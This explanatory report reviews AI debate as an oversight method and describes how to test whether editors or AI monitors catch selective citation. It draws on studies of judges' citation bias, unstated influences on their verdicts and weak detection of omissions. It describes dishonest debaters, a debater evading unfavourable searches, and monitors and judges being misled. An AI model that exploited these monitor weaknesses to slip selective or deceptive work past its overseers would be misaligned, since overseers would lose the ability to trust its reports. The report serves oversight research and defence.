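A large gap in ability between the judge and the debaters is also a problem. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated models' general ability on a scale like the one used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They estimated that across a 400-point gap, oversight would succeed only 51.7% of the time with debate, though the other three methods they tested would do much worse, at between 9.4% and 13.5%.

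### When the evidence is an open literature

In the reading experiments, both debaters had the whole story, typically about 7,000 tokens, or perhaps 5,000 words. Each question had one correct answer, and the story contained the evidence for it. Khan and colleagues say it is an open question how well their approach would work when debaters have to quote from published research.

An opponent in a debate about the supplement first has to search for the trials the memo omits, and may find only some of them. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, accepts every trial that either side cites, and uses the earlier assumptions about how informative each trial is. The memo already cites the four favourable trials.

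| Missing trials that the opponent finds | Probability that the supplement works |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 54% |
| All 6 | 13% |

If the opponent finds half of the missing trials, the judge still leans slightly towards the supplement. But the judge should lower their confidence further than the table suggests, because even one omitted trial shows that the memo is incomplete and may have left out others.

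An opposing debater can't point out that a trial was left out if neither debater found it. Suppose each debater has a 70% chance of finding a given trial. If their searches are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. If they are copies of one model that use the same search engine and type the same queries, both could miss it as much as 30% of the time. When two such debaters agree that no other trials exist, the judge learns little more than if only one had said so.

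The judge then has to decide how much each omitted trial matters. A passage in a story can settle when a conversation took place, but a seventh trial of the supplement only adds to the evidence, and its size, dose and participants may differ from those of the first six. The memo's defender will probably say that the missing trials were too small, and the opponent will say the same of the cited ones. Unless the judge has fixed quality criteria in advance, the verdict may go to whichever debater sounds more expert. Debaters may also know too little to make a persuasive case, as Khan and colleagues found when they informally tried debate on difficult science questions.

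An open literature has an advantage over a story hidden from the judge, because the judge can usually look at the evidence. The opponent doesn't have to persuade the judge that a trial exists if the judge can open the report.

### Arguments too long to check

A debater might make an argument so long and complicated that neither the opponent nor the judge can find the faulty step. Theorists have worked on this problem for several years. In the original proposal for debate, the honest side might have needed an impossible amount of computation to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that the honest side can win with a manageable amount of work, even if the dishonest side does vastly more.

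The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The estimator can express doubt about a claim without identifying the exact flaw. According to Elasky and colleagues, the aim is to reduce the risk of arguments that persuade the judge but are hard to evaluate. They note that their own experiments tested a simpler kind of debate, so the results don't show whether prover-estimator debate works in practice.

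A reviewer can also replace one overwhelming check with several small ones. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe an organiser who must decide whether a long conference schedule has any conflicts. The organiser checks requirements at random, so an AI system can't steer the checks away from a conflict. If the schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements, checking 20 of them has a 40% chance of finding the problem.

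More checks also mean more opportunities for human error. If the organiser wrongly reports a conflict in 2% of checks, a perfect schedule will pass all 20 only about two-thirds of the time. When Zhang and colleagues calculate how long a review should be, they allow for this as well as the reviewer's expertise and fatigue.

To find omitted trials, the reviewer needs a list compiled independently of the supplement memo, because a random sample of the memo's own citations can't include a trial it left out. If a trial register lists all ten trials, the reviewer can pick three at random and look for them in the memo. The chance that the memo cites all three is one in 30.

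### When one side is plainly right

Debate can create false balance by making one-sided evidence look evenly divided. Suppose researchers have run 20 trials of a treatment and each debater may cite four. The judge sees four trials on each side whether the full record is 16 to 4 in favour or 16 to 4 against. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, a journalist who always reported one result for each side slowed policymakers' learning in a similar way.

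In one version of Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, an AI system chose which answer to defend, and an opponent always had to argue for the other. Compared with having no opponent, the judge did slightly worse when the system had chosen correctly and much better when it had chosen wrongly. Requiring an opponent is therefore more useful when the first system is often wrong. Engels and colleagues add that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

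The simplest remedy is to let the opponent agree. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could endorse a solution, and an opponent who searches hard for missing trials and finds none should be able to say so. The debaters should also give the judge the full count, in this case 16 to 4, before discussing individual trials. The judge needn't declare a winner, either. When Khan and colleagues set aside human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the verdicts on those were 94% accurate.

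A correct verdict isn't enough either, because debaters can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. An opponent will correct a misleading selection if doing so helps it win, but may ignore facts that help neither side. In a debate about whether the supplement prevents falls, for example, neither debater has much reason to mention its price. The ministry can reduce this problem by asking whether to recommend the supplement to everyone over 65, since that is the decision it has to make. Cost and side effects then become reasons to vote for or against the recommendation.

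### Setting up a debate about the memo

Both debaters should be able to open the same databases and full texts, as they could in the reading experiments. An opponent who can read only abstracts may miss a caveat that undermines a trial. Their searches can differ, and using two different models or giving them different starting queries makes it less likely that both will miss the same trial.

The ministry should also require a record of each debater's searches, including the queries, the results and the documents it opened, because the judge can't otherwise check a claim such as "we found no other trials". Software should keep this record so that the debater can't edit it. If the memo's defender opened six unfavourable trials and cited none of them, the opponent can point to the entries. A debater could avoid finding such trials by never searching for "no effect on falls", but the opponent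 can point out that omission too.

Debaters should get credit for conceding points. Khan and colleagues worked hard to stop their debaters from conceding, because models often gave up when defending the wrong answer, which made the judge's job unrealistically easy. A ministry wants debaters to concede in such cases, but the scoring has to allow it. In the 2026 training experiments, the critic's reward rose only when the proposer's fell. One set of instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it could still lose the debate by agreeing.

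A ministry could have each side begin by listing what it accepts in the other's case. The memo's defender might accept that all ten trials exist, and the opponent might accept that four of them found fewer falls. The debate could then focus on whether the ten trials are comparable. The judge should also ask for a source for each important concession, because a model may give up a sound point under pressure.

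The judge should be able to open the sources. In Khan and colleagues' study, AI judges were right about 76% of the time after a debate and 92.5% of the time when they had the story itself. The ministry may not have anyone with time to read ten trial reports in full, and it would have to measure how often a particular judge notices an omission. But a debate can help the judge decide which passages to check. A judge who turned to the isotope passage would have learned in a minute whether Eddie was on a hike or at dinner. An editor with an hour for the supplement should check the trials that the two debaters describe differently.

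## Testing whether a reviewer or AI monitor catches selective citation

A ministry might screen its memos with an experienced editor, a pair of debaters or an AI monitor (a language model that reads reports and flags suspect ones). Counting the omissions each one finds won't show how many it missed, because nobody knows the total. The ministry can test them by planting some omissions itself.

### Building matched reports

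The test starts with balanced, well-cited reports on questions where experts already know the evidence. From each report, the ministry makes a second version that misleads although every citation in it is accurate. A balanced report on the supplement, for example, would describe all ten trials and say who took part. The ministry could alter it in any of these ways:

- *Remove a contrary study.* The largest trial that found no difference disappears.
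- *Remove a caveat.* The report still gives a trial's result but no longer mentions that a third of the participants dropped out.
- *Remove a limit on scope.* The report no longer says that the participants had a deficiency.

A deletion shortens the report and may reduce the number of citations, so a reviewer could score well just by flagging short reports. The ministry should therefore fill the gap with an accurate, cited sentence that has no bearing on the conclusion, perhaps about how one trial recruited its participants. It should also swap one background sentence for another in the intact reports, so that signs of editing don't reveal which reports had the deletion. Both versions should argue for the same claim. Each reviewer should see only one version of any report and shouldn't know how many the ministry has altered.

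It is hard to remove every trace of a fact from a document. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from notes of medical consultations and found that about a third of the candidate facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check by a panel of AI models. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Research reports also repeat information, so a deleted trial may still appear in a summary or be counted in a total.

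The test also needs decoys, which are reports that rightly leave something out. A decoy for the supplement might omit a retracted trial, or one that enrolled only children. A reviewer who objects to every uncited trial would catch the planted omissions but also wrongly flag the decoys. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used similar decoys to test AI judges, which are language models that score or check another system's output. The judges had to notice when an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. In the decoys, a newer document had updated the cited standard without replacing it, so the citation was fine.

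### What to measure

The basic results are how often the reviewer flags altered reports (detections) and intact ones (false alarms). Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who flags every report detects every omission.

A flag should count as a full detection only if the reviewer names what is missing. "The report may not consider all the evidence" could apply to any report, but an editor can check "the largest trial found no difference and isn't here." Shah and colleagues similarly counted a catch only if the judge said that the cited document had been replaced.

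A monitor's stated reason can show that it found the omission, but not that nothing else influenced its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels identifying who wrote an answer shifted AI judges' verdicts, yet the judges almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations. To find out whether a factor sways a monitor, the ministry has to change that factor and see whether the verdict changes.

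The last measure is how confident readers are in the conclusion after seeing the review. Suppose readers of the intact report give the supplement a 30% chance of working, and readers of the selective version give it 70%. If the monitor's comments lower the second group's estimate to 40%, they have removed three-quarters of the error. But if the comments also lower the first group's estimate from 30% to 10%, the monitor may just be making everyone more doubtful. If the ministry has instead removed a favourable trial, a good review should raise readers' confidence.

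### Why the number of citations has to match

Many AI judges favour answers because they have citations, as people did in Ding and colleagues' trust experiment. Early studies tested this with invented sources. According to *Belief in Authority* (2026), Chen and colleagues added fake references to paired answers in 2024. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye and colleagues had a language model make up a plausible book as the source for a sentence, with a random surname, year and page number. *Belief in Authority* objects that such insertions aren't very realistic.

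The bias persists in newer models. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, showed judges 200 pairs of answers with the same content, where one answer also had source labels and other citation-like material. The judges could call a tie, which would have been correct. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the added material 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length didn't explain the preference.

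Telling a judge to ignore citations can also make it miss real differences in support. In another set of pairs, both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out a necessary step in its support. With no special instructions, GPT-5.5 always chose the better-supported answer. Under the strictest instructions to disregard presentation, it chose that answer only 2% of the time and called nearly all the other pairs ties. Zhao and colleagues restored the rate to at least 97% with a two-stage process that first removes the citation display while recording any gaps in support, but this cost five to six times as much.

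The bias can also run against answers with more citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) had four open models judge more than 12,000 pairs of cited answers to scientific questions. All four favoured answers with more varied sources more strongly than human experts did, but one was much less likely to choose an answer with more citations overall. The direction of the bias is hard to predict for a new monitor, so matching the number of citations across answers is safer than correcting for the bias afterwards.

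### REFLECT

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, May 2026) presents the closest existing test on research reports. Its benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs, each containing an original and a copy with one planted fault. The fault is in the final report in 200 pairs and in the record of how an AI agent did the research in the other 272. A language model planted each fault by editing only one place. Two annotators then checked that the edited version had the intended fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit had caused no other major problem.

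Fourteen AI judges scored the two versions separately. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original higher, so ties counted as failures. The table shows success rates for five of the judges. In a "faithfulness" fault, the text misuses, invents or leaves out evidence.

| AI judge | All faults in reports | Faithfulness faults in reports | Faithfulness faults in the agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
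| GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% | 51.8% | 19.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5% | 43.4% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 33.7% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0% | 37.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 30.1% | 23.5% |

These rates are poor, but 50% isn't the chance level here, because a judge that gave every report four out of five would score zero. Some failures may therefore occur because the scale is too coarse for one small fault to change the score. REFLECT also doesn't measure how often a judge would flag an intact report.

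REFLECT has two categories called "evidence omission", and neither quite matches selective citation. In final reports, the term means stating a claim without enough support. One edit replaced a report's detailed list of links between a UN water target and other development goals with a remark that the literature "converges on this broad interconnectedness". A reader can see from the report alone that this support is thin, but a report that omits a contrary trial may look well supported.

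The category for the agent's reasoning is closer to selective citation, because it covers relevant evidence that the agent collected and then didn't use. In one example, an agent had found two sources on whether stimulating housing reduces brain inflammation in mice. The edited version of its notes dropped both and went straight to what was still unknown. This is like an adviser opening six unfavourable trials and citing none of them, except that the missing evidence here was favourable.

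REFLECT gives little evidence on whether omission is harder to detect than fabrication. The paper separates the two only in a chart covering GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its tables combine them under faithfulness. It reports that judges found omissions in reports more easily when they assessed one passage at a time. For all report faults combined, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 38.0% to 55.3%. But assessing passages separately is unlikely to reveal a trial that the report never mentions.

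AI systems that review scientific papers also miss many planted errors. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best of seven systems found 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers. Each error changed a finding, result or conclusion, so the faulty text was in the paper.

### Omissions compared with additions

In the clearest comparison, Fox and colleagues gave judges the transcript of a consultation and a note of it. Some notes lacked a fact from the transcript, others had an added or altered one, and each was paired with a version without the flaw. The researchers calculated how often a judge scored the flawed note below the unflawed version, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on additions and alterations, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

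Fox and colleagues favour the explanation that an omission leaves the judge no text to point to. Rewording the instructions and taking several votes barely helped. Listing the facts in the transcript first, then checking the note for each one, worked better.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score the whole note, average of eight attempts | 8.3% | 6.5% |
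| Give a yes-or-no verdict, eight attempts combined | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List the facts, check each separately, flag if a critical one is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts within one long response | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best of these methods missed most omissions. The third method caught none when the note still mentioned the removed fact elsewhere. People may not do much better, though the gap between their detection rates for omissions and other errors seems smaller. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and other errors.

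*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a different task. Language models reviewing answer keys detected wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. After the researchers adjusted for false alarms on correct keys, the models were no longer clearly better than chance at detecting missing answers.

For a research report, listing the facts first means listing the comparable studies before reading the report, then checking it for each one. This matches the search procedure for finding omitted evidence. It is harder than Fox and colleagues' task because their judges had the whole transcript, while a monitor of research reports has to find the missing studies outside the report.

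### Monitors with and without search

A memo that cites the only four trials in existence can be word-for-word identical to one that cites four trials and omits six others. A monitor that reads only the memo cannot tell the two apart, so it will flag the complete memo as often as the selective one. It can do better only if the text contains clues or if its training included the missing trials. The direct-support monitor has the same limit, because it checks only the posts it receives. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, found that models given only a claim and its context were much less reliable at identifying how the claim misled when the explanation depended on omitted or outside information.

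A monitor with search can in principle find the six trials. No one seems to have published a comparison of monitors with and without search on reports that omit a contrary study, but research on related tasks suggests the benefit may be modest. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined how often a second search helps an AI fact-checker. For 19 claims, the first search missed some of the evidence even though the collection contained all of it. Follow-up searches found the rest for at most three of those claims.

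Access to evidence also doesn't guarantee that a judge will use it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges with tools that checked whether a database transfer had worked. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also seen a false assessment attributed to an expert, and it still marked the transfer as failed.

An incomplete record of which standards have been replaced can be worse than none. The judges in Shah and colleagues' experiment saw the titles, dates and edited abstracts of the old and new standards. In one condition, they also saw an entry from a record of replacements from which the researchers had deleted half the links. Where a link was deleted, the entry wrongly listed the old standard as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations with deleted links each judge caught.

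| AI judge | Caught without the record | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

After a warning that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma caught most of the cases the record had led it to miss, but false alarms also returned. A trial register with missing trials could likewise cause a monitor to miss selective citation. The ministry should run its test with the report alone, with a complete list of studies, with a list that has gaps, and with open search. Comparing the results would show whether search is worth paying for.

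### How the test can mislead

A report altered for the test has one planted omission in an otherwise balanced text, while an adviser who writes a selective memo may shape the whole argument around what is missing. That consistent slant could make the memo easier to spot or more convincing, so it is hard to predict whether the test overestimates or underestimates how often a reviewer or monitor would catch real selective citation.

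Fox and colleagues measured the difference by running their methods on 261 notes from commercial products. With its original threshold, the method that listed and checked facts in one response flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission, up from 36.9% in the planted test. But it also flagged 44.2% of the notes that reviewers had cleared, up from 6.2%, because real notes leave out many small things. Some of these false alarms were probably real omissions that the reviewers had missed. A monitor that does well on planted omissions still needs a trial on real reports, and probably a new threshold.

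The "balanced" version also depends on someone's judgement. Fox and colleagues first considered using clinicians' notes as their standard, but an AI-assisted check found that all 98 differed from the transcript in some way that mattered. Experts who disagree about a subject would also disagree about what a balanced report on it should say. For example, each side in the dispute over the US Department of Energy's climate report would probably consider the other's version selective.

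One precaution is to ask experts with different views to independently list the studies that any fair report must include, and to remove only studies that appear on every list. The test would then cover only clear omissions, so good results wouldn't show that a monitor can handle contested ones.

Models may also have been trained on the literature. A monitor without search could then catch selective citation in a famous controversy but miss it for a new drug. The ministry could test for this by writing a small library of fictional trials for a fictional supplement. It would know exactly which trials exist, and no model could have been trained on them.

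### What a flag is worth

Good test results can still mean that most flags are wrong, because most reports may be sound. In the following example, all the figures are invented. A monitor flags 70% of selective reports and 20% of sound ones, and one report in ten is selective. Out of 1,000 reports, the results would be:

| | Selective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
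| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |

Only 70 of the 250 flags (28%) are right, so an editor who treats every flag as proof will wrongly accuse 180 authors. A flag is still useful because it raises the chance that a report is selective from 10% to 28%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 4%.

Suppose a person needs two hours to check a report properly and always reaches the right answer. Checking the flagged reports takes 500 hours and finds 70 selective ones, or about seven hours for each. Checking all 1,000 would take 2,000 hours and find 100, or 20 hours each. The additional 30 would take 50 hours each to find, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the reports are for.

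The cost changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Flags that are right | Hours of checking per selective report found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 7.1 |
| Monitor detects 90% instead of 70% | 33% | 6.0 |
| False alarms fall from 20% to 5% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Half of all reports are selective | 78% | 2.6 |
| One report in 100 is selective | 3% | 59 |

Reducing false alarms saves more time per discovery here than improving detection, although better detection also finds 20 more selective reports. Flags that name the missing trial could save even more time. If a person can check each one in 15 minutes, the time per discovery in the original example falls from seven hours to just under one.

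A small test can't measure these rates precisely. If a monitor raises 20 false alarms on 100 intact reports, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. If one report in ten were selective and the monitor caught 70% of those, between 21% and 37% of its flags would be right. Going from planted to natural omissions adds more uncertainty. With the same share of selective reports, about 40% of flags would be right at the rates from Fox and colleagues' planted test, but only about 18% at the rates from real notes.

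The ministry should also check some of the reports the monitor passes. In the invented example, a random sample of 50 unflagged reports would contain two selective ones on average. If people find eight, the monitor is missing far more than the test suggested.
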